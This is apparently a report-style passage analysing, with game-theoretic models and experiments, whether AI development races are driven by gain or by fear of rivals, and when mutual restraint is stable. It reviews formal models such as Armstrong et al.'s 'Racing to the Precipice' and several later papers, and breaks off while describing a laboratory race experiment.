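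It also matters whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. If it can, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons, and a state that prepares to attack gives itself away. Combining the two conditions produces four situations:

| | Weapons for attack and defense look alike | Weapons for attack and defense look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is easier** | Each state's precautions threaten the other, and a race is most likely | Peaceful states can identify themselves, but an aggressor has a real advantage |
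| **Defense is easier** | States may misread each other, but both can still be safe | Both states can be safe and can show that they are peaceful |

A new technology is hard to place in this table before anyone has built it. Rivals may not know whether it will favor attack or defense, and the same research may serve both. A cautious government would probably plan for the case in which attack is easier than defense and offensive weapons look like defensive ones, and this planning would contribute to the race it fears.

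Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, distinguishes greedy states, which would expand even if they felt perfectly safe, from security seekers, which only want to protect what they have. In this report's terms, a greedy state has a gain motive and a pure security seeker has only a fear motive. A security seeker that arms may convince its rival that it is greedy, so the rival feels threatened by its intentions as well as its weapons. Conversely, a state that mistakes a greedy rival for a security seeker may leave itself open to attack.

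### How a small chance of aggression makes everyone arm

Two security seekers who knew each other's motives should be able to avoid a race, because they are in a stag hunt, where neither wants to cheat if the other cooperates. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that a small doubt about each other may still lead them to race, even if their leaders understand perfectly how a spiral of mistrust works. They quote Jervis, who attributes the problem partly to leaders not understanding the spiral.

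In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If both hold back, each gets 0. A player that builds pays a cost c, which only that player knows. If it is the only one to build, it also gains μ (the Greek letter mu) from having better weapons than its rival, and the other player loses d. Here μ measures what a player gains from being ahead and d what it loses from being behind, so they correspond roughly to the gain and fear motives. A player that expects its rival to build with probability p gets (1 − p)μ − c by building, and −pd by holding back. It therefore builds if

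c < (1 − p)μ + pd

Suppose d is 100, μ is 4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 80. The 5% of players whose cost is below 4 are aggressive, meaning they build regardless of what their rival does. The other players therefore face at least a 5% risk of an armed rival, so those with a cost below 8.8 will build too, which brings the share to 11%. An 11% risk leads everyone with a cost below about 14.6 to build, or 18% of players. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

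Everyone arms, although 90% of pairs contain no aggressive player. Each player loses 40 on average, and nobody gains an advantage. Making aggressive players rarer does not prevent this. With a μ of 0.4, only one player in 200 is aggressive, but the same reasoning still leads everyone to arm, though it takes more steps.

The chain breaks if few players are almost as willing to arm as the aggressive ones. Suppose 5% of players still have costs below 4, but everyone else has a cost between 40 and 80. A 5% risk is enough reason to arm only for players with costs below 8.8, and nobody has a cost between 4 and 8.8, so the other 95% can safely hold back. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their result with a 1997 model by Kydd, which has only greedy states and security seekers, so a few greedy states give the security seekers no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström's general condition for the chain to reach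 everyone is that, for every cost c, the share of players with costs no higher than c must be at least c/d.

The race also depends on each player being unsure about the other. If everyone knows one player's cost of arming and that player is not aggressive, there is an equilibrium in which the two usually hold back. Even uncertain players may escape the race by talking first. This is surprising, because lying carries no penalty and every player has a reason to sound peaceful to keep its rival unarmed.

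Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk is still informative. Players with very low costs of arming pose as doves and then arm against other doves. Players with high costs also call themselves doves, but hold back if the other player does the same. Those in between call themselves hawks. Two hawks both hold back, while a hawk and a dove both arm. The players in between accept this because they care most about matching their rival, and calling themselves hawks removes the uncertainty about what the rival will do. Two doves know that neither has costs in the middle range, and this gap breaks the chain of fear that would otherwise lead both to arm. If aggressive players are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

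A peaceful player can still be deceived by a rival that only pretends to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one and later abandoned the agreement. Talk cannot help if most players would arm even against an unarmed rival. Baliga and Sjöström think this is likely where striking first brings a large advantage, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

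Their model shows that fear can be enough to cause a race, but not how often it does. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they assume mistrust is the problem. Supporters of deterrence would reply that wars happen when an aggressor meets too little resistance, and that arms can keep the peace by making an attack too harmful to the attacker. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) later found that toughness on one side gives the other more reason to be tough if conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, it gives the other side a reason to back down. One state's weapons program is therefore less likely to provoke a race if both sides expect a conflict to be ruinous.

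### Is fear only gain seen from the loser's side?

One might object that fear of a rival is not a separate motive from the desire for gain. A developer that fears a rival's victory could simply be worried that the rival will get the gains. And if nobody stood to gain from a technology, nobody would build it, so there would be nothing to fear.

The objection is right about developers for whom losing only means missing out on profits, such as the company with payoffs of 100 and 0. If the winner had to share its profits equally with the loser, that company would have no reason to fear losing. But sharing profits would not protect the buyer who valued an object at 0 and would lose 20 if a rival held it, because that buyer's loss does not come from missing out on profits.

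Established firms are harder to classify, since one could fairly describe the fear of the monopolist with the unused patent as a desire to protect profits it already has. But the monopolist would still welcome a halt to the race that a newcomer seeking the same profits would refuse.

Fear of a rival may depend on a belief that someone is greedy, but the developers in a particular race can all be afraid without any of them being greedy. The United States and Russia worried about Ukraine's missiles because other countries wanted them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the race starts with players who would gain by arming alone. If there were no chance of facing such a player, there would be an equilibrium in which everyone held back. A very small chance is enough to make the race inevitable, although most of those who arm would gain nothing by arming against an unarmed rival. Even if there were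 no such chance, two players who expected each other to arm would both do so.

A related argument holds that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals. If a state only wants to be ahead, its rival's gain is by definition its own loss, so fearing the rival's gain and seeking its own are the same motive. Powell (1991) offered a different explanation in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but they still refuse to cooperate when war would do a rival so little harm that it could use its advantage against them. Cooperation becomes possible again when the use of force is no longer at issue.

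Suppose an agreement would make one state richer by 10 and its rival richer by 20. If the rival has no way to use its extra wealth against the first state, the first state should accept. But if war would do little damage and the rival could use its advantage to seize 15, the first state would end up 5 worse off and should refuse. The first state cares about the gap only because of what the rival could do with it.

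The same reasoning applies to a technology race. A rival's lead is a reason for fear only if the rival can use it against the loser, for example by conquering its territory or taking its existing customers. A government may have good reason to fear a foreign lead in a technology with military uses, but much less reason to fear one in a consumer product.

Many arguments for racing combine both motives. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that the United States and China would race towards an AI system with general human-level abilities even if they knew it was unsafe, because only the winner would enjoy supremacy and the loser would forfeit its sovereignty. Supremacy is an exclusive gain, while the loss of sovereignty would leave a state far worse off than today. A government that did not want supremacy would still have the second reason to race if it thought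 its rival might want supremacy.

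## What formal models of the AI race assume about motive

Anyone modeling a race has to decide what each side gets if it wins, if it loses and, in some models, if nobody builds the technology. These payoffs are an assumption about motive, even in papers that never discuss it. Some models of the AI race describe developers that have nothing to fear from a rival, while others describe states that want only safety. Several leave out the possibility that nobody builds the technology, so readers can't tell from them which motive is at work.

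### Enmity is the whole stake

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The variable e, called enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

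Suppose that n teams choose their safety without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, so each wins one time in n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each unit of chance is worth the difference, se. The team therefore gains εse/μ by cutting corners. But its own AI also becomes more dangerous, which costs it ε in the one case in n where it wins. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives

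s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and a μ of 0.5, an enmity of 1 leads both teams to choose a safety of 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75%. At an enmity of 0.5 the risk falls to 50%, and at 0.25 it falls to zero. More teams make the race more dangerous. Five teams with an enmity of 0.25 would choose a safety of 0.4, which means a 60% risk where two teams would take none.

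Enmity, e, is the difference between the payoff for winning, 1, and the payoff for losing, 1 − e. In this report's terms it is the whole stake, although the name suggests fear or hatred of a rival. The model doesn't specify N, the payoff if nobody builds AI, so N could be anything. With an enmity of 0.5, a losing team gets 0.5. If today's world is also worth 0.5, that team is no worse off than today, so teams race purely for gain. If today's world is worth 1, a winning team is no better off than today, so teams race purely from fear. A team chooses a safety of 0.5 in either case.

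A team's motive can be inferred from its enmity only when the enmity is very high. A team with an enmity of 1 gets 0 from a rival's success, the same as from a disaster. If it prefers today's world to a disaster, a rival's win would leave it worse off than it is today, so fear accounts for at least part of its stake in the race.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. With two teams and a μ of 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

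| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak seldom wins, so it has little to lose from making its own AI more dangerous. Stronger teams then reduce their safety too, to stay ahead of it. If everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the best team and the runner-up. If enmity is 0.5 and the best team leads by 0.1, it chooses a safety of 0.2. The runner-up could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.1, which would make winning worth less than 0.1. Losing to an AI with a safety of 0.2 is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the runner-up doesn't try. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the best team could be completely safe.

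In this model, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add an element of chance. They found that a race is usually more dangerous if it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead increases the chance of winning by more. Rivals that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners on safety. In a highly decisive race, making everyone's capability public is worse on balance than letting each side know only its own. In a less decisive race, it is often better. The race is still safest when no side knows even its own capability.

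Which case fits AI depends partly on what drives progress. A lead in computing power should be fairly decisive if progress comes mostly from adding computing power to known methods, but the leader has less reason to expect to stay ahead if progress depends on new ideas.

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the variable e, but instead of "enmity" they call it the opportunity cost of losing, which suggests a missed profit more than a hated opponent. The mathematics is the same, and a higher e makes teams less careful whether it stands for lost profit or enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, uses a model to show that hostility also affects which rival takes the risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind avoids a dangerous technology until it has caught up.

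The information result covers only information about capability, since every team in these models already knows how much its rivals want to win. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model, two states arm because neither can be sure that the other is peaceful, and talking can prevent this. A government could therefore make a race safer by revealing what it intends, but revealing that it has nearly caught up could make the race more dangerous.

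### Models in which losing does no harm

In other models, fear cannot be a motive because a loser ends up no worse off than if it had never raced. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. Teams earn a small benefit in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Careful teams pay for safety in every round. Careless teams save that money and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The paper simulates a population of these teams, in which the more successful ones attract more imitators.

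If the prize is large and close, the outcome depends mainly on speed and the risk of a setback. If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, prizes arrive 1.5 times as quickly when everyone is careless, but a team keeps its prize only if it avoids a setback. The group therefore does better by being careful if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But a careless team takes the entire prize from a careful one, so carelessness spreads unless the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams cut corners although they would all be better off if nobody did, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Below 33%, they argue, regulation would only slow a race that benefits the group.

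In the model, when the prize is far away, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize, so most teams are careful unless the risks of a setback and of getting caught are both low. When those risks are moderately low, teams may be more careful than is good for the group.

A team that loses this race misses the prize but isn't harmed by the winner's having it. It may also earn less along the way. With the values that Han and colleagues use, a careful team earns 1 per round alongside another careful team and 0.6, still a positive payoff, alongside a careless team that isn't caught. Teams that turn careless because their rivals are careless are therefore responding to the risk of missing the prize or earning less, not to fear of harm from a rival's winning.

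*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks. Each country either proceeds at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B, both positive. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

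Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and each unit of chance is worth A − B. The two countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a stag hunt if c is larger. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have had 60 each at the normal pace. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to.

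Abraham and colleagues write that a country accelerates "fearing" that caution would give its rival a decisive advantage, but in their model the country that comes second gets 20, so it is better off than if AGI had never existed. If one subtracted 60 from both the winner's payoff (A) and the loser's (B), the winner would get 40 and the loser −40, and fear of losing would make up half of the stake. But A − B would still be 80, so each country would accelerate under the same conditions as before.

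The two versions differ on whether the countries would choose to stop altogether, an option the model leaves out because it assumes that one of them is certain to develop AGI. With payoffs of 100 and 20 and a c of 30, each country can expect 30 even if both accelerate. They would agree to slow down but not to stop. With payoffs of 40 and −40, each can expect −30 from the same race and would rather stop.

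Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. This makes restraint easier if AGI is still distant, much as in Han and colleagues' model. Suppose c is 10, meaning a country gains 10 overall by accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable if the normal pace earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn at least 10 more per round.

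### Four worlds, each with a winner

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the benefit the winner keeps. If the AI escapes control, both states lose C, which can be far more than 1. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of losing control.

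The results fall into four types, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, which makes the game a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it.

In the model, the result depends on how much harm a loss of control would do, relative to the value of winning. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and the outcome depends fairly closely on capability. The states race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, are in a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times, and both pause if it is greater. If one state would win nine times in ten, Subversion occurs when the harm is between about 1 and 3.7 times the value of winning. The stronger state then pauses because it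 can probably win safely, and the weaker one takes the risk because it would otherwise almost certainly lose.

Roussel and colleagues attribute Preemption to fear of the rival's advantage, but in their model a defeated state never gets less than 0. A pause in this model means developing superintelligence as safely as possible rather than giving it up. One state wins even if both pause, so the model has no payoff for today's world. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they have measured the stake, which could reflect either motive. Their finding that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause more likely would hold for both.

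### A coefficient for rivalry

One recent model does include a separate term for the harm that a rival can do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, measure a country's security as its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by ψ (the Greek letter psi), which they call the rivalry coefficient:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

If the winner reaches a capability of 1 and the loser stays at 0, W is 1, L is −ψ, and N is 0, so ψ is the ratio of fear to gain. In the simple contest at the start of this report, a developer refused a verified halt only if its gain motive was more than three times its fear motive. By that test, a country would refuse the halt if its ψ were below one third and accept it if its ψ were higher.

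Catalini and colleagues conclude that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma because ψ is positive. But one more unit of capability adds the same amount to a country's security whatever ψ is, so a country with a ψ of 0 would race just as hard. The value of ψ affects how bad the race's outcome is for both countries. If both reach a capability of 1, each has a security of 1 − ψ, which is worse than a mutual halt only if ψ is above 1. At lower values, a halt would not improve their security under the formula alone. Their dilemma then comes from a danger outside the formula, that both will neglect safety to go faster.

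The formula also cannot describe a country that races purely from fear. Without the first term, a country would gain nothing from its own capability, because building more AI does not reduce the rival's capability. Fear can cause a race only if a country expects its own AI to stop the rival's AI or protect against it.

### How danger can make restraint stable

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post published in August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, models a race in which both sides really can stop. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. If one side builds it, that side is certain to win. If both try, each has an even chance. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L. The four payoffs are

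- T = (1 − q)W − qD for the side that races alone
- R = 0 for each side if both hold back
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − qD for each side if both race
- S = (1 − q)L − qD for the side that holds back alone.

Since R is zero, temptation is simply T. It is positive as long as (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means that q is below

q* = W/(W + D)

Each side wants to race against a rival that holds back only when q is below q*. Exposure, P − S, equals (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which is positive at any q below 1, so each side prefers to race if the other is racing. The game is therefore a stag hunt when q is between q* and 1.

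L does not appear in q* because a side deciding whether to break an agreement compares winning with nobody building, and it loses to its rival in neither case. The prospect of defeat, however terrible, therefore gives a side no reason to race against a rival that is holding back.

Suppose W is 10 and D is 100, so that q* is 9.1%. If q is 5% and L is −10, racing alone is worth 4.5, compared with 0 for mutual restraint. Racing together is worth −5 and holding back alone is worth −14.5, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. If q is 20%, racing alone is worth −12, and each side would rather hold back as long as the other does.

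How sure of the other does each side need to be? If it believes that the other will hold back with probability b, it expects (1 − b)S from restraint and bT + (1 − b)P from racing. Restraint is better if

b > (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T))

With q at 20%, W at 10 and D at 100, the answer depends on how bad losing would be:

| L | Races alone (T) | Both race (P) | Holds back alone (S) | Exposure (P − S) | Belief needed (b) |
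|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | −16 | −20 | 4 | 25% |
| −10 | −12 | −20 | −28 | 8 | 40% |
| −40 | −12 | −32 | −52 | 20 | 62.5% |

A side with nothing to fear from its rival will hold back if it sees a one-in-four chance that the rival will too. A side that would lose 40 needs to be fairly confident of the rival's restraint. In this model, the gain motive and the danger determine whether restraint can be stable, and the fear motive determines how much trust restraint requires. A larger prize also raises the trust required. If W were 20 and L were −10, q* would be 16.7%, so a q of 20% would still produce a stag hunt, but each side would need to be 75% sure of the other.

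The fear motive also affects whether the two sides want an agreement at all. When W is 10, L is 0 and q is below about 4.8%, each side expects to gain from racing and prefers it to a mutual halt. When L is −10 instead, both prefer the halt at any q above zero, though each would be tempted to cheat if q were below 9.1%.

The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that countries could not agree to stop building AGI unless the chance of disaster was well above 50%. By the formula, q* is 50% only if a disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good. If a disaster is nine times as bad, q* is 10%.

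### What the result rests on

The threshold q* depends heavily on the size of W relative to D, and people may reasonably disagree about that. One reader of the post objected that the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own purposes, which might be as good as human extinction would be bad. The same reader added that building superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If leaders think this way, W may be close to D, and restraint is stable only if the danger is near 50%.

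The model also assigns the same risk, q, to a side that builds alone as to one in a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams neglect safety when a rival is close, which suggests that a lone builder would face less risk. Suppose that racing carries a 20% risk, but a side building alone could take its time and cut the risk to 5%. Building alone would then be worth 4.5 again, so each side would be tempted to break an agreement, even though the risk in a race is well above q*. With an L of −40, the two sides would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. With an L of −10, a side would rather lose to a careful lone builder, which is worth −14.5, than join a race worth −20, but it would still prefer to be the one that builds. The stability of an agreement therefore depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be in the hands of a developer with no competition. To keep an agreement without being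 watched, a developer has to believe that even its own careful project would be too risky.

Both sides have to believe this. If one government puts the risk at 20% and another at 5%, the second is tempted to cheat, and the first has good reason to doubt its promises. The second government resembles the small share of aggressive players who set off the arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's model, but it may have ordinary ambitions and simply be more optimistic about safety.

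The post's model may also make restraint look harder than it is, because it assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome and only the winner's mistakes can cause a disaster. If a loser's AI could also escape control, joining the race would add to the danger. The author notes in the comments that each side might then prefer to hold back even if the other raced, provided the danger was great enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a milder version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. They found that this makes teams less careful, since each relies partly on the others' efforts. But teams in their model can choose only how carefully to build, not whether to build.

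The paper assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so fear makes up half the stake. It correctly reports that the threshold q* does not change without this assumption or when one side has better odds, but the side with better odds may still prefer a race to a mutual halt if the danger is low.

### States that race only from fear

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that states want above all to survive. Advocates of an American project to build superintelligence usually argue that superintelligence would give its first owner overwhelming military power, so the United States must build it before an adversary does. Katzke and Futerman accept that it would give this power and that states are rational and well informed, and argue that the race is therefore too dangerous to enter.

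If superintelligence would let one state overpower the others, its rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They would hold back only if they did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or expected to win. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. Katzke and Futerman think a project of this size would be hard to keep secret, and a rival that expected to win would have to be close enough to make victory uncertain. They add that superintelligence would give its first owner such power only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have so much power at home that liberal democracy would probably not survive.

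Each danger makes winning less attractive, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in what they call a trust dilemma, a stag hunt in this report's terms. But that conclusion depends largely on their assumption that states only want to survive. Such a state gains nothing from superintelligence if nobody else has it, so its W is zero or less. In the post's formula, q* is then zero, and any danger at all is enough for a stag hunt. A state that wanted to dominate others would have a large W and might still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

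Katzke and Futerman would reply that they took the assumption from their opponents, who say that the United States has to race to protect itself, not to expand. Their case is strong against anyone who makes that argument sincerely, but much weaker against someone who wants the United States to win for what it could do with the victory.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of war and loss of control. The countries now have more to gain from holding back together, but each still does better by racing, whatever the other does.

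The game changes only when they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They argue that a lead in AI might not bring world domination, because the leader would need to be far ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centers. A country then gets 3 from either racing alone or mutual restraint, so it has nothing to gain by breaking an agreement. As in the post, the smaller gain removes the temptation, while the loser's payoff stays at 0.

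Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with these payoffs. Strictly speaking this is correct, but racing is still at least as good as restraint in every case, and better if the rival races. A country would have to be completely certain that its rival will hold back before it could do so itself without lowering its expected payoff. If racing alone were worth 2, it would need to be only 50% sure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to attach little weight to the exact numbers, and note that a disaster may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would help their case. Their own doubts about the value of winning would help it too, because if a lead in AI does not let the winner dominate others, then losing is less bad and a payoff of 0 for holding back alone is too low.

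They argue that a country cannot be certain its rival will race whatever happens, and that its own conduct affects what the rival does. They do not claim that a country with such certainty should hold back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, restate the case without payoffs and add that a country that starts a race may lose it. This objection applies to both motives, but it should trouble a fearful government most, because by racing it may turn a rival that was not yet racing into the opponent it feared.

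## Experiments on why people refuse to cooperate

Formal models predict what players will do, given assumptions about what they want. Experimenters can test these predictions by paying volunteers to play the games and changing one payoff at a time. Most of these experiments compare temptation (the gain from defecting against someone who cooperates) with exposure (the loss from cooperating with someone who defects).

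### Refunding contributors or making everyone pay

People who would all benefit from a joint effort may hold back for two reasons. Their contribution may be wasted if too few others join in, or the effort may succeed without them. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Dawes, Orbell and colleagues removed one reason at a time. A money-back guarantee returned people's contributions if the effort failed, while a "fair share" rule made everyone contribute if it succeeded.

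To see what each rule changes, suppose that six people have $10 each, and that everyone receives $20 if at least four of them give up their $10. They end up with these amounts:

| Rule | Gives, effort fails | Keeps, effort fails | Gives, effort succeeds | Keeps, effort succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $0 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Money-back guarantee | $10 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Fair share | $0 | $10 | $20 | $20 |

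The guarantee removes the loss from a failed effort, and fair share removes the $10 reward for free riding. In three replications, Dawes and colleagues found that contributions were no higher with the guarantee than in the standard game, but significantly higher with fair share.

Dawes and colleagues had expected this, because a guarantee can give people a reason not to contribute. Someone who thinks it will persuade the others to contribute expects the effort to succeed anyway, and so expects $30 for keeping the money but only $20 for giving it. Under fair share, someone who expects success gets $20 either way and has no reason to hold back. The participants' predictions about one another gave this explanation some support, but the researchers concluded that people's motives must also play a part. Resentment could be one of them, since even with a guarantee a contributor may end up with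 $10 less than a free rider.

The result suggests that temptation is the bigger obstacle, but in this kind of game, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, even a selfish player may want to give. If exactly three of the other five people give, the sixth gets $20 by giving and only $10 by keeping.

### Three answers about temptation and exposure

In a prisoner's dilemma, experimenters can vary the two incentives separately by changing T, the payoff for defecting alone, and S, the payoff for cooperating alone. *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) used four such games and found that the temptation to defect and exposure to the other player's defection both helped predict behavior, with temptation having the larger effect. People were also more likely to cooperate if they had earlier coordinated on the best outcome in other games, especially if they had played those games with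 the same partner throughout.

Mengel reached the opposite conclusion in a 2018 meta-analysis of 73 games in which people played once or with randomly changing partners. Exposure best explained the differences in cooperation, and temptation explained nothing further once Mengel controlled for exposure and the gains from mutual cooperation.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 participants to find out why people refuse to cooperate. They measured temptation as (T − R)/T, exposure as (P − S)/P and the gains from mutual cooperation as (R − P)/R. After a preliminary experiment with 62 people, they designed eight games, one for each combination of high and low values of the three measures. In one experiment, students and online workers played all eight games without learning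 any results until the end. In the other, 1,609 online workers played one game each.

Four of the eight games show what happened when one measure changed and the other two stayed the same. The last three columns give the share of people who cooperated.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Students, all games | Online workers, all games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
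| More exposure | 600 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| More temptation | 800 | 500 | 200 | 90 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| Smaller gains from cooperating | 600 | 500 | 400 | 180 | 38% | 50% | 47% |

Across all the games, exposure had no reliable effect in any of the three experiments. When people played all eight games, a rise of ten percentage points in temptation lowered the cooperation rate by about four points among students and five among online workers. Temptation had no detectable effect on people who played only once. Only the gains from mutual cooperation affected cooperation in every experiment. Among people who played once, a ten-point rise in those gains raised the cooperation rate by about 1.8 points.

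In the last row of the table, raising P from 200 to 400 cuts the gain from mutual cooperation from 300 to 100, but it also doubles exposure in money terms, from 110 to 220. Part of the fall in cooperation could be a response to exposure. This seems unlikely to explain much of the fall, because lowering S alone raised exposure from 110 to 180 and had no reliable effect on cooperation.

### Why the answers differ

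In many of the games in Mengel's data, a pair earns at least as much in total when only one player defects as when both cooperate. For example, if T is 10, R is 5, P is 2 and S is 1, the pair earns 11 when only one defects and 10 when both cooperate. Raising S in such a game reduces exposure, but it also increases the pair's total when only one defects, which gives people who care about the total another reason to risk cooperating. When Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed the 36 prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation earns the pair the most, the estimated effect of exposure fell by more than four fifths and was no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample may help explain the loss of significance, but it does not explain why the estimate shrank so much.

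The studies probably disagree about temptation because they differ in how many games people play. Someone who sees T rise from 600 to 800 between two games is likely to notice the bigger reward for defecting, while someone who plays once has nothing to compare it with. Ahn and colleagues' result fits this explanation, since their participants also played a series of games. But those participants learned the outcome of each game before the next, so a bad experience could have affected their later choices. Gächter and colleagues call their own explanation speculative. People who see only the payoffs change may also feel that the experimenter expects them to respond. AI developers can watch the prize grow from year to year, which makes them more like the people who played several games.

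Expecting betrayal may matter a great deal even if the size of the possible loss does not, so the finding on exposure doesn't rule out that people worry about exploitation. In the experiment where each person played one game, people who felt certain that the other player would cooperate were about 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who felt certain that the other would defect. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people who expect a defector mostly defect anyway, however much or little they would lose by cooperating. The causation could also run the other way, since people who intend to defect may assume that others will too.

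The three developers at the start of this report had the same stake and exposure, but they also differed in their gains from mutual cooperation, R − P. The developer with only a gain motive would lose 25 by moving from a mutual race to mutual restraint, the one with equal motives would gain 25, and the one with only a fear motive would gain 75. If developers respond to payoffs as these volunteers did, those that race from fear should be the easiest to persuade to stop together. This is an extrapolation, because every payoff in Gächter and colleagues' games was positive, so nobody could end up worse off than before the experiment.

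### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the earlier model by Han and colleagues into a game for pairs of online volunteers. Each volunteer ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

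The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it took nine on average. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the winner's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% risk of losing everything.

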